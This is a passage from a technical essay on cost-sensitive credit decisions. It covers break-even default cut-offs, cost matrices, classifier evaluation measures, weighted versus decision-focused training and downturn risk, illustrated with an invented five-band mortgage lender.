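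Knox and colleagues compared these distances with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even the strictest favored driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't have to meet real-world standards.)

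These designers made the opposite mistake from the cautious bank by setting the penalty for a crash far too low. They may have done so because a car that has barely learned to drive crashes constantly, and under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked. Similarly, a lending system that starts by approving applicants at random can learn to refuse everyone. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

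They also asked the research teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Trial and error can miss a wrong penalty, because a car may do well in its tests under a reward function that would also give a far more dangerous car an acceptable score. The nine reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe the research of that period and are weak evidence about cars now on the road.

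As one remedy, the paper proposes expressing every result in money, so that designers can add results together without inventing weights. Some of these prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This is easier for a lender, because most of what it wants to count is already in dollars.

### One baseline for every entry

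A cost matrix is easy to fill in incorrectly. Elkan's example is the matrix that comes with the German credit dataset, a public set of loan records for testing credit models. The matrix's entries are costs, so higher numbers are worse.

| | Customer would default | Customer would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Approve | 5 | 0 |

Elkan argues that the matrix's two entries for refusal must be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer is good or bad. The matrix instead sets a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. The 1 can be defended as the profit the bank gives up, but the matrix then counts that profit as a loss when the bank misses it and not as a gain when the bank earns it.

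He shows the problem with four customers, one for each cell of the matrix. The bank gains 1 from the good loan it made, loses 5 on the bad one, and gets nothing from the two refusals, for a net loss of 4. If four customers had all borrowed and repaid, it would have gained 4. The true difference is 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The mistake does less harm than this suggests, because it doesn't change which applicants the bank should approve. The German matrix and a corrected one both have a break-even probability of default of one in six. The German matrix adds 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column, so the difference between approving and refusing stays the same. It also ranks policies correctly for a fixed group of applicants, but it fails when the groups differ, for example when a bank is deciding whether to advertise. Under this matrix,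 a thousand new customers who all borrowed and repaid would add nothing to the bank's results.

Counting the same amount twice can change which loans a bank approves. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Causal Classification*, Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues (2021) warn that analysts often count a benefit both as a gain from the correct decision and as a cost of the corresponding mistake. If the invented bank counted $9,000 as a gain on each repaid loan and again as a cost of each good loan refused, its cut-off would rise from 13.0 to 23.1 percent. It would still approve bands A to D because none of its applicants fall between those figures, but a bank with such applicants would approve loans that lose money on average. Counting the loss from default twice makes a bank too strict. If a risk department claimed a $60,000 gain for every default it prevented while the bank also recorded a $60,000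 loss for every default that happened, the cut-off would fall to 7.0 percent and the bank would refuse band D.

Elkan advises working in benefits instead of costs, and measuring them all from the bank's position just before the decision. G should therefore be the profit that one more loan adds, so the industry's 2025 average of $785, which is net of overheads, is too low. If the invented bank used $785 for G and $60,000 for B, its cut-off would be 1.3 percent. It would approve only band A and lose 47 percent of its profit, even though it had applied the formula correctly.

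Published ratios of B to G are mostly assumptions. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* assumes that a lender needs four repaid loans to make up for one written-off loan, which gives a break-even probability of 20 percent. It describes this in a footnote as a simplification and adds that the results hold with other numbers. The German matrix has a ratio of five.

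The industry averages for 2025 give a rough figure for mortgages. Suppose a lender earned the average revenue of $11,879 on every loan, including those that later defaulted, and lost a quarter of the average balance on each default. The ratio would be about 7 if making the loan added nothing to the lender's costs, and about 14 if half the average cost of making a loan was avoidable. The break-even probability would be between roughly 7 and 13 percent. Most lenders sell their loans and don't bear such losses, so the figures better suit a lender that has to buy its bad loans back.

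### Loans with different amounts at stake

A single cut-off assumes that G and B are the same for every applicant. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015) argue in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* that this is unrealistic in credit scoring, because customers have different credit lines and bring in different profits. They give each case its own cost matrix.

Two mortgage applicants each have a 10 percent chance of default, and each would bring in $9,000 if they repaid. The first is making a large down payment, so a default would cost the bank only $20,000. The second is putting down very little, so a default would cost it $120,000. The expected profit is $6,100 on the first loan and −$3,900 on the second. The bank breaks even at a default probability of 31 percent on the first loan and 7 percent on the second, so with a single cut-off of 13 percent it would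 approve both and expect to lose money on the second.

G can vary even more. At Rocket Companies, it is $16,000 on a direct loan and $560 on a correspondent loan. If a default on either cost $60,000, the break-even probability of default would be 21 percent for the direct loan and 0.9 percent for the correspondent loan.

Elkan gives another example from credit cards. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2 percent of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full price. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. On these figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is below 15.5 percent, but a $10,000 purchase only if that chance is below 2.1 percent. The bank can therefore be right to refuse a large purchase that is almost certainly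 legitimate.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues also propose a score for a rule, called savings. It is the percentage by which the rule reduces the total cost of mistakes, compared with approving everyone or refusing everyone, whichever is cheaper. In the five-band example, approving everyone costs $2.64 million in bad loans. Approving bands A to D costs $2.06 million in mistakes of both kinds, a savings score of 22 percent. Approving only band A costs $5.14 million, a score of −95 percent, so a bank with that policy would do much better to approve every applicant without using a model.

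When costs differ from loan to loan, the lender has to estimate them for each one. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001), a newsletter post, describes Elkan's work with Bianca Zadrozny on cases where the costs and the probabilities are both unknown and must be estimated from data. For a mortgage lender, B, the loss on a default, is the harder cost to estimate. The bank observes it only on the few loans that defaulted, and those borrowers may differ from its current applicants.

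A lender that can estimate these amounts can also charge an applicant more instead of refusing the loan. The lender breaks even on an applicant with default probability p when G equals pB ÷ (1 − p). For band E that is about $25,700, nearly three times what the bank earns on a repaid loan now. Charging that much might be illegal or drive applicants away, and higher payments could cause defaults. But the calculation still shows how far a refused applicant is from being profitable.

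### Choosing a model when the costs are uncertain

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, writes that the relative costs of the two kinds of error are "typically extremely difficult to determine", even in financial services. For bank loans, these costs also change with the economy. A bank choosing between two models may therefore want the one that works well across a range of costs.

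The AUC, the ranking score many credit analysts use, averages over a range of costs, but Hand shows that the weight it gives each cost depends on the model. If the user picks the best cut-off for every possible cost ratio, the AUC is equivalent to an average of the resulting losses, weighted by how often the model gives each score. Two models with different spreads of scores get different weights, so comparing their AUCs is like measuring two people with different rulers. The weights shouldn't differ, because the cost of a default doesn't depend on which model the bank is testing. The AUC has other interpretations that avoid this problem, but under those it still doesn't measure the bank's costs.

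Hand's replacement, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. Let c be the cost of refusing a good loan divided by the combined cost of the two mistakes, which is the break-even probability. An analyst finds the model's lowest possible loss for each c from 0 to 1, then averages these losses using a fixed weight for each c. To get the H-measure, the analyst divides that average by the average for a useless model and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a scale from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one.

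The standard curve is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical and highest where the two mistakes cost the same. It suits mortgages badly because less than 5 percent of its weight falls at or below 13 percent, the invented bank's true value. Hand advises researchers who know more about their costs to use their own curve and report the standard version as well.

*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a new standard curve that depends on how common each outcome is. With the five bands, where 4.4 percent of applicants would default, the curve peaks where one default costs as much as turning away about 22 good loans. That is closer to a lender's situation than equal costs, but the default rate doesn't determine how much the lender loses on each default.

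Flores and colleagues show that log loss, the usual training loss, is an average over every possible cost ratio, with extra weight on extreme ones. They propose averaging only over ratios that someone with relevant knowledge considers plausible. A mortgage lender might choose break-even probabilities from 5 to 20 percent, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 4. If the range is narrow, the lender may be able to use its midpoint instead of averaging. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows that the midpoint gives nearly the same result for the paper's own cost-weighted version of accuracy.

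These scores have no units, but the expected maximum profit measure, which Verbeke and colleagues include in their framework, is in money. To calculate it, an analyst finds the most profitable cut-off for each possible combination of costs and benefits, then averages the profits, weighting each by the probability of its combination.

Suppose a default is equally likely to cost the bank $30,000 or $90,000, depending on house prices. At a $30,000 loss, the five-band bank should approve bands A to D and would make $7.419 million. At a $90,000 loss, it should approve bands A to C and would make $5.967 million. The expected maximum profit is the average of the two, $6.693 million.

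The bank gets the expected maximum profit only if it learns the loss before it sets the cut-off. A mortgage lender usually has to set the cut-off first, so it should use the average loss, $60,000, and keep the cut-off at 13.0 percent, for an expected profit of $6.549 million. The expected maximum profit is $144,000 too high as a forecast, though it may still be useful for comparing models. Uncertainty about the loss does not in itself justify refusing more people, unless many defaults could happen together and threaten the bank.

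### How much a wrong estimate costs

Lenders never know these amounts exactly, but in the five-band example, even large mistakes about B often cost little. If the bank believes a default costs it $70,000 when it actually costs $60,000, its cut-off falls from 13.0 to 11.4 percent. It then refuses band D and gives up $72,000, or 1.1 percent of its profit. This weakens the objection that the formula only replaces an arbitrary cut-off with an arbitrary price.

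| Bank's estimate of B (true value $60,000) | Who gets a loan | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|
| Below $21,000 | Everyone | 8.9% |
| $21,000 to $66,000 | A to D | None |
| $66,000 to $141,000 | A to C | 1.1% |
| $141,000 to $441,000 | A and B | 12.2% |
| $441,000 to $1.79 million | A only | 47.1% |
| Above $1.79 million | No one | 100% |

The bank could set B at more than double its true value and still earn almost 99 percent of the possible profit. If it left out G, the cut-off would fall to zero, and the bank would refuse everyone and earn none of the possible $6.549 million.

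A small error in the cut-off costs the bank little because the bank wrongly refuses or approves only applicants who are close to breaking even. If t is the break-even probability, the expected profit on a loan is (G + B)(t − p), which is close to zero when p is close to t. If applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off, doubling the error quadruples the lost profit.

The objection is stronger when the estimate could be wrong by a large factor, as with the confusion between $785 and $9,000, or when the true loss changes after the bank has made its loans. If house prices collapsed and each default cost the bank $150,000, a bank that had kept its 13 percent cut-off would make $3.9 million, compared with $5.0 million if it had approved only bands A and B. A lender can still include that risk in the figure B, where other people can see it and argue about it.

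### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The break-even rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 13 in 100 borrowers default when it predicts a 13 percent chance of default. Flores and colleagues prove that the best cut-off for a calibrated model equals the cost ratio. If the model isn't calibrated, the bank can search past loans for the cut-off that would have earned the most. Other researchers have shown that this is equivalent to recalibrating the model.

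A correct cut-off can still produce bad decisions if the predicted probabilities are wrong. If the five-band bank's engineers duplicated defaulters' records until they made up half of the training data, the predicted odds of default would be about 22 times too high. With its cut-off at 13 percent, the bank would then refuse everyone whose true default probability was above 0.7 percent and lend only to band A. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the distortion, which here means dividing the predicted odds by 22.

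Calibration isn't sufficient either. A model that gave every applicant a default probability of 4.4 percent would be perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 applicants as a whole. That probability is below the cut-off, so the bank would approve everyone, including band E, where it loses $585,000. Chi and Birbil similarly point out that a well-calibrated model can still lead to poor decisions if its estimates are imprecise near the cut-off.

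For a bank that has been too cautious, the estimates near the new cut-off are also the hardest to check. If it has lent only to band A, its records contain no outcomes for borrowers with a default probability above 0.5 percent. To adopt the formula's cut-off of 13 percent, it has to rely on predictions for three bands where it has never lent. It could raise the cut-off in stages, starting with band B. About six of the 300 borrowers in that band will default if the model is right, compared with about 39 if their true default probability is 13 percent. The difference should start to appear well before the loans mature.

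## Whether error costs belong in training or in the decision

The break-even rule applies the costs of the two errors only after the model has estimated each applicant's default probability, so training doesn't use them. If approving a bad loan costs nearly seven times as much as refusing a good one, including those costs in the loss function might produce a more useful model, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

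### Three ways to use the costs

Weighted training multiplies the loss on each past case by the cost of getting that case wrong. With the amounts from the five-band example, a loan that defaulted would count 6.7 times as much as one the borrower repaid. Duplicating records in proportion to these costs has the same effect. The argument for weighting is that every model makes mistakes, so training should steer those mistakes toward the cases where they cost the lender least.

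Elkan advised keeping error costs out of training, getting accurate probabilities, and applying the costs afterwards. On this view, an applicant's chance of default doesn't depend on what the default would cost the bank. If falling house prices raise that cost from $60,000 to $90,000, the bank lowers its cut-off from 13.0 to 9.1 percent and keeps the same model.

Decision-focused learning trains the model directly on the quality of the final decision. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines the loss as the true cost of the decision the prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best possible decision. In one example, a delivery company predicts travel times and then picks a route. A bad prediction for a road that no sensible route would use does no harm, so it adds nothing to the loss.

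For a mortgage, this decision error is $60,000 if the bank approves a bad loan, $9,000 if it refuses a good one, and zero if it decides correctly. Predictions of 1 percent and 12 percent for the same loan have the same decision error, because the bank approves the loan in both cases.

That makes training difficult. Training algorithms adjust a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, but a small step changes the decision error only if it moves an applicant across the cut-off. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a smoother substitute, the SPO+ loss. They prove that, given full knowledge of the probabilities, minimizing it also minimizes the decision error if the uncertain costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. A loan that either earns $9,000 or loses $60,000 doesn't meet those conditions, so a lender can't rely on the proof.

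### Learning and choosing

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) argues that weighted training can backfire. The paper uses the term "aligned learning premise" for the assumption behind such training, which is that a model trained on the user's objective will perform better on that objective because the objective influences what the model learns.

They explain this by separating two parts of training. The model learns patterns that distinguish, for example, sick patients from healthy ones, and it chooses what number to report given those patterns. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing the number, but it can weaken the incentive to learn the patterns.

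Suppose a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Let q be the chance that a patient has pneumonia, given everything the model has learned to detect in the X-ray. The prediction that makes the weighted loss smallest is:

99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

With more than two classes, the prediction for each class is its weight times its probability, divided by the sum of those products over all the classes. The effect on learning follows in four steps:

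1. With a weight of 99, a true chance of 1 percent becomes a prediction of 50 percent, 10 percent becomes 91.7 percent, and 50 percent becomes 99.0 percent.
2. The prediction therefore hardly changes over most of the range. It is 97.7 percent for a patient with a 30 percent chance of pneumonia and 99.6 percent for one with a 70 percent chance.
3. Learning to tell those two patients apart barely changes the prediction, so it barely reduces the loss.
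4. Training changes a model only in ways that reduce the loss, so there is little pressure to learn the difference.

The effect can be large. Suppose the model could learn to split a group of patients with a 50 percent chance of pneumonia into equal halves with chances of 30 and 70 percent. Without weights, the split lowers the average log loss by 0.082. With a 99-to-1 weight, scaled so that the two weights average 1, the split lowers it by 0.003, about one twenty-fifth as much. Autor and colleagues point out that making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because engineers would offset the change by training in smaller steps.

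If this is right, a lender could fix the outer alignment of its objective by putting the correct costs into the loss function but still end up with a worse model.

### The experiments on images

Autor and colleagues tested the premise on two kinds of images. They trained a neural network on 70 percent of 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with a single condition or with none, and used the rest to check and test it. They trained a different type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public collections of small pictures that researchers use to test image classifiers. In most of the experiments, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other.

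The researchers trained each model with and without the weights, then used the formula above to convert the unweighted model's predictions. They ran each version five times and compared the two on the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to reduce. They also measured "classification utility", which counts each correctly classified image in proportion to its weight.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
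|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | None |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | None |
| All conditions, rarer ones weighted more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training every time. Except for infiltration, the worst run with weights applied after training beat the best run of weighted training.

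Without the conversion, though, the unweighted model did worse on the pneumonia task than the weighted one. So an engineer who plans to leave the cut-off at 50 percent is better off using weighted training than ignoring the costs.

Utility improved much less than loss, because a better probability estimate often leads to the same decision. This is clearest in the cat experiment, where the loss fell by more than a quarter but the model was already classifying almost everything correctly.

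### Whether the result carries over to loans

This result may not apply to mortgages. The models sorted images into many classes, whereas a default model predicts only two outcomes. Autor and colleagues mention earlier work by three of them in which a model only had to decide whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. The effect was statistically significant but "economically small". They suggest the problem gets worse as the prediction task becomes more complex.

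The weight of 99 is also extreme. The next table applies their formulas to the five bands, using both that weight and the invented bank's ratio of 6.7. The reward for learning is how much the loss falls when a model learns to split a group into slightly safer and slightly riskier applicants, divided by how much it falls without weights. As before, the two weights average 1.

| Band | True default probability | Prediction, weight 6.7 | Reward for learning, weight 6.7 | Prediction, weight 99 | Reward for learning, weight 99 |
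|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.69 | 33.2% | 1.33 |
| B | 2% | 12.0% | 1.56 | 66.9% | 0.67 |
| C | 6% | 29.9% | 1.30 | 86.3% | 0.29 |
| D | 12% | 47.6% | 1.04 | 93.1% | 0.16 |
| E | 30% | 74.1% | 0.64 | 97.7% | 0.07 |

With a weight of 99, training gives the model little incentive to distinguish band D from band E, the distinction the bank most needs. With a weight of 6.7, the predictions stay well spread out and the reward for learning near the cut-off is about the same as without weights. The flattening that Autor and colleagues describe is therefore mild at a realistic cost ratio for mortgages. It would matter more to a lender that feared very large penalties for each default.

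Part of the X-ray result may also have a simpler cause, which is that what the model learned depended heavily on a few images, including their quirks. Only about three in every 1,000 training images showed pneumonia, and a weight of 99 gave them 23 percent of the total weight. In the five-band example, defaulters would have a similar share of the weight, but it would be spread over 44 of every 1,000 applicants.

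Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all the data are equally noisy. They doubt it because the unweighted model did worse before they converted its predictions. But unconverted predictions are ordinary probabilities, which would do badly on the weighted loss however much the model had learned. The experiments show that weighting can do harm, but not how much of the harm comes from weaker incentives to learn.

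### The case for concentrating on the cut-off

Supporters of decision-focused learning have a different objection to ordinary training. When a bank's fraud investigators can check only a few transactions a day, ordinary training still puts as much emphasis on accurate probabilities for transactions that nobody will check as for the most suspicious ones. For this setting, *A New Perspective on Classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) reports higher expected profit from a model trained to rank the cases most likely to get attention.

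Similarly, log loss rewards a model of mortgage default for distinguishing an applicant with a 0.2 percent chance of default from one with a 0.5 percent chance, although the bank will approve both. This does no harm if the model can also predict accurately near the approval cut-off, but a very simple model may be less accurate there because it was fitted to distinguish between safe applicants.

Suppose the bank's model can divide the five bands into only two groups, a safer one and a riskier one. The model gives everyone in a group the same default probability, and the bank applies its 13.0 percent cut-off to that probability.

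| Riskier group | Default probability in that group | Average log loss | Who gets a loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to E | 7% | 0.1648 | Everyone | $5.964m |
| C to E | 12% | 0.1538 | Everyone | $5.964m |
| D and E | 18% | 0.1540 | A to C | $6.477m |
| E only | 30% | 0.1603 | A to D | $6.549m |

Log loss is lowest when bands C to E form the riskier group. That group's default probability is just under the cut-off, so the bank approves everyone, including band E. Separating only band E gives a higher log loss but $585,000 more profit. Weighting defaults by 6.7 doesn't fix this, because the weighted loss is also lower with C to E together. Training on decision error fixes it, because that loss is lowest when band E is on its own.

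The conflict disappears if the model can form all five groups, because the most accurate probabilities then also lead to the most profitable decisions. The lender's gain from decision-focused training therefore depends on how limited its model is. Elmachtoub and Grigas found the same pattern in shortest-route experiments, where their method's advantage generally grew as the model's assumptions became less realistic. A linear model trained with their loss beat a random forest when the true relationships were highly nonlinear.

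A lender that has to use a simple scorecard, perhaps because a regulator wants to understand it, has the best reason to try decision-focused training. The case is weaker for flexible models. *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* (2025) reports that neural networks trained only on the decision-focused loss didn't consistently make the best decisions. Well-tuned networks learned very similar patterns whether they were trained on that loss or on ordinary squared error. Switching the loss mainly changed the constants added at each layer, which for a lender would be much like moving the cut-off.

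Predicting several quantities separately can also lead to worse decisions when a decision depends on a combination of them. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* constructs cases in which predicting first and deciding later is arbitrarily worse, and others in which it is the best possible method. The size of the gap is closely related to how the uncertain quantities are correlated.

Mortgage defaults and the losses on them move together because both depend on house prices. Suppose prices are equally likely to rise or fall. If they rise, an applicant has a 4 percent chance of default and a default costs the bank $30,000. If they fall, the figures are 20 percent and $90,000. A bank that multiplies the average probability, 12 percent, by the average loss, $60,000, expects defaults to cost it $7,200. The true expected cost is $9,600, because most defaults happen when prices fall and each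 one costs more. With a $9,000 gain on each repaid loan, the bank would expect to make $720 on this applicant but would lose $1,680 on average.

The bank can correct this without decision-focused training. It can estimate the average loss on loans that defaulted, which would be $80,000 here, and multiply it by the default probability.

Computing time is unlikely to be the deciding factor for lenders. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* that decision-focused methods often have to solve a difficult optimization problem repeatedly during training. But the decision on a single loan takes only one comparison with a cut-off.

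### Comparisons on credit data

The fullest comparison is *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022), by the same team that studied fraud investigators. It covers nine public datasets, three on credit and the others on fraud, marketing and customers who cancel a service. The researchers trained each of three types of model with three losses: ordinary log loss, log loss weighted by cost, and the expected cost of the predictions. The last is the closest to decision-focused learning. They then tried several cut-offs, including the usual 50 percent and a separate break-even cut-off for each case.

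The table shows each combination's savings score, averaged over all nine datasets.

| Model and training loss | Break-even cut-off for each case | The same, after recalibration | 50 percent cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 36% | 35% | 6% |
| Logistic regression, weighted | 14% | 36% | 37% |
| Logistic regression, expected cost | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 41% | 40% | 12% |
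| Neural network, weighted | 13% | 36% | 40% |
| Neural network, expected cost | 36% | 39% | 34% |
| Boosted trees, ordinary | 41% | 40% | 13% |
| Boosted trees, weighted | 30% | 37% | 32% |
| Boosted trees, expected cost | 39% | 36% | 38% |

Ordinary training with a break-even cut-off did best overall. Using the costs in training helped only logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, and only slightly. This fits the argument about limited models. The differences between training methods were small compared with the damage from a bad cut-off. Leaving the cut-off at 50 percent eliminated more than two-thirds of the savings from an ordinary neural network.

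Weighted models did badly with the break-even cut-off because that combination counts the costs twice. Weighting has already raised the predicted default probabilities, so the correct cut-off is 50 percent. If the five-band bank trained with a weight of 6.7 and kept its 13.0 percent cut-off, it would reject applicants whose true default probability was above about 2.2 percent. It would lend only to bands A and B and give up 12 percent of its profit. This mistake is easy to make when one team trains the model and another sets the cut-off.

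The study also measured the damage to the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Ordinary models scored 0.07, weighted models between 0.13 and 0.16, and models trained on expected cost between 0.19 and 0.24. Recalibration, which adjusts predictions to match observed frequencies, brought all the scores to 0.07 or 0.08.

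On the three credit datasets, recalibration raised the average savings of the models trained with costs from 24 to 47 percent, from 29 to 32 percent, and from 36 to 42 percent. These gains were measured at the break-even cut-off, so much of the improvement comes from no longer counting the costs twice. Duplicating defaulters' records distorts probabilities in the same way as weighting, and a lender can also correct that distortion by recalibrating.

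Recalibration didn't always recover all the savings. With it, the weighted neural network reached savings of 36 percent, compared with 40 percent for the ordinary one. This is only weak evidence for Autor and colleagues' claim that weighting weakens learning, because the weighted network also reached 40 percent when it used the 50 percent cut-off without recalibration.

In *Cost-Sensitive Stacking*, Lawrance, Guerry and Petrides (2023) tested where to use error costs in a "stacked" model, in which a final model combines the predictions of several others. They used 12 datasets, four of them on credit risk. Stacks that used costs in the decisions of both the first models and the final one generally did best. Those that used costs only in the first models did worst, so giving the final model cost information through its inputs did not make up for the lack of a good final cut-off.

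The stacks were no better than a single random forest on three of the credit datasets. The forest saved 42, 31 and 50 percent, while a stack with a random forest as its final model saved 39, 30 and 41 percent. Scores for the fourth dataset are hard to interpret because they are near 1.8 on a scale that the paper describes as running from 0 to 1. In 12 of their 15 designs, Lawrance and colleagues also weighted the first models' predictions by how costly each model's mistakes had been, then trained the final model on the weighted predictions. This generally didn't help. They never put costs into a loss function, so their results support careful cut-offs but don't test the kind of weighted training Autor and colleagues criticize.

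For a lender with a flexible model, the evidence favors training the model to predict accurate probabilities of default and then applying error costs when making the lending decision. This method does at least as well as the alternatives in most of these comparisons. The lender can also use the probabilities to set interest rates and estimate future losses, and it doesn't need a new model whenever the cost of a default changes.

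### A test on mortgages

None of this evidence comes from mortgages, where selling the house limits the lender's loss on a default. For one of their credit datasets, Lawrance and colleagues assumed that the lender loses 75 percent of the credit line when a borrower defaults, three times the illustrative figure used earlier for mortgages.

A useful test would use one lender's records, including what it earned on each repaid loan and lost on each default. Researchers would train a simple scorecard and a flexible model in all three ways, with the same applicants and variables. They would tune each version with equal care and choose its cut-off on loans they hadn't used for training. They would then compare profit in dollars on loans from later years, including a period of falling house prices, and repeat the test for cost ratios from about 4 to 19.

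If weighted training earned less even with the right cut-off, the concern about weaker learning would apply to mortgages. If decision-focused training earned more with the scorecard but not with the flexible model, the scorecard's limits would explain the gain. If all three methods earned about the same, a lender could choose the easiest one to check, which is probably ordinary training with a separate cut-off.

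The test would need many applicants, because the methods would disagree mainly about people near the cut-off, whose loans make or lose little on average. If two methods disagreed about 5 percent of applicants, researchers would need roughly 25,000 applicants to distinguish a 1 percent difference in profit from chance. They would also need outcomes for some people the lender had refused, because its own records cover only the loans it made and so can be used to test only stricter rules.

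## What profit gains and what it leaves out

The break-even rule and decision-focused training both treat expected profit as the lender's goal. A lender that has only tried to avoid defaults should earn more by adopting that goal. Some experiments support this, though they used car loans and microcredit rather than mortgages. But profit also leaves things out, including some the lender cares about.

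### Experiments with car loans and microcredit

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to software. The software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the human underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 6.8 percent lower. The borrowers were risky and the loans expensive, with an average interest rate of almost 19 percent, and about 23 percent of the loans defaulted. In an appendix covering 141,023 loans, the software's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher and its default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower.

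The software estimated the risk of default, so the experiment didn't test a profit objective against a default objective. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same rate, so the riskiest borrowers in each tier paid too little. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and a lender is most likely to win the ones it has underpriced. The humans did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment therefore supports estimating default risk accurately and charging for it, which can both raise profit and reduce defaults if the earlier decisions were poor.

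The advantage may not hold everywhere. Khoei's *When Models Fail* finds that the use of automated underwriting varies considerably between car lenders and within them.

A study of three microcredit lenders comes closer to testing selection for profit. According to Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the research, the study used data from experiments that randomly approved applicants near each lender's usual threshold, so the researchers could see how people the lender might normally refuse had repaid. They trained models to predict the profit on each loan, then calculated what would have happened if the lender had approved only the most profitable third of these applicants.

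| Lender | Gain in profit margin, most profitable third | Gain when the third comes equally from each income group |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Philippines | 8.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Average of all three | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |

In Bosnia, the third country, the models couldn't reliably predict which applicants would be profitable. Selecting for profit also moved lending away from women, poorer people and those with less education.

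A bank can raise its average profit per loan and still lower its total profit. In the five-band example, the bank earns an average of $8,655 a loan if it approves only band A and $6,894 if it approves bands A to D, but approving A to D almost doubles its total profit. A manager whose target was profit per loan would refuse bands B, C and D, just like a manager who had to keep the default rate under 1 percent.

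Neither study ranks the same applicants once by default risk and once by expected profit. The nearest comparison is Dobbie and colleagues' estimate that a British lender could gain 21 percent by predicting long-run profit. The two rankings can differ a great deal. Suppose one applicant has a 1 percent chance of default but would otherwise refinance within a year and bring in only $2,000. Another has a 5 percent chance of default and would otherwise bring in $14,000. If a default costs the lender $60,000, the safer applicant is worth $1,380 on average and the riskier one $10,300.

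### Losses that arrive together

The break-even rule uses only averages, but a bank can fail in one bad year even if its loans make money on average. If defaults were independent, this risk would hardly matter. A bank that approves bands A to D expects 29 defaults, and the actual number would usually be between about 19 and 39. About 95 more defaults than expected would wipe out the profit.

Defaults are correlated, because many borrowers can lose their jobs at once in a recession and the value of their houses can fall. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a recession during the life of the loans. In a recession, each applicant is four times as likely to default as in normal conditions, and a default costs the bank $105,000 instead of $40,000. These figures leave each band's average default probability and expected profit unchanged, so the bank still approves bands A to D under the break-even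 rule.

| Who gets a loan | Expected profit | Profit in normal conditions | Profit in a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | $6.549m | $7.457m | −$1.622m |
| A to C | $6.477m | $7.009m | $1.687m |
| A and B | $5.748m | $5.998m | $3.494m |
| A only | $3.462m | $3.525m | $2.898m |

Band D adds just $72,000 to expected profit but makes the result in a downturn $3.3 million worse. A bank with little money in reserve would be right to refuse it. A manager who approves only band A can't give the same reason for refusing band B, because band B makes money even in the downturn.

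The bank can include this kind of caution in its calculation as a cost of capital, the return its owners want on money they leave in the business to absorb losses. In *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity*, Palaisti (2026) calculates the return on lending as the promised margin minus funding costs, operating costs, a capital charge and the expected loss from default.

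Suppose the invented bank holds enough capital to cover a loan's average loss in a downturn, and its owners want a 10 percent return on that capital. A band D loan would lose about $33,100 in a downturn, so its capital charge is about $3,310, more than its expected profit of $720. A band C loan has a charge of about $1,200 and an expected profit of $4,860. The bank would therefore approve loans in bands A to C.

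The board could also limit total risk directly, for example by requiring that the loans as a whole not lose money in a downturn. Under that rule, the bank could approve bands A to C and about 50 people from band D. Palaisti's paper on corporate loans uses an illustrative limit of 12.5 percent on any one industry's share of new lending. A mortgage lender would more naturally limit its lending in any one city, because the closure of a large employer there could cause many defaults.

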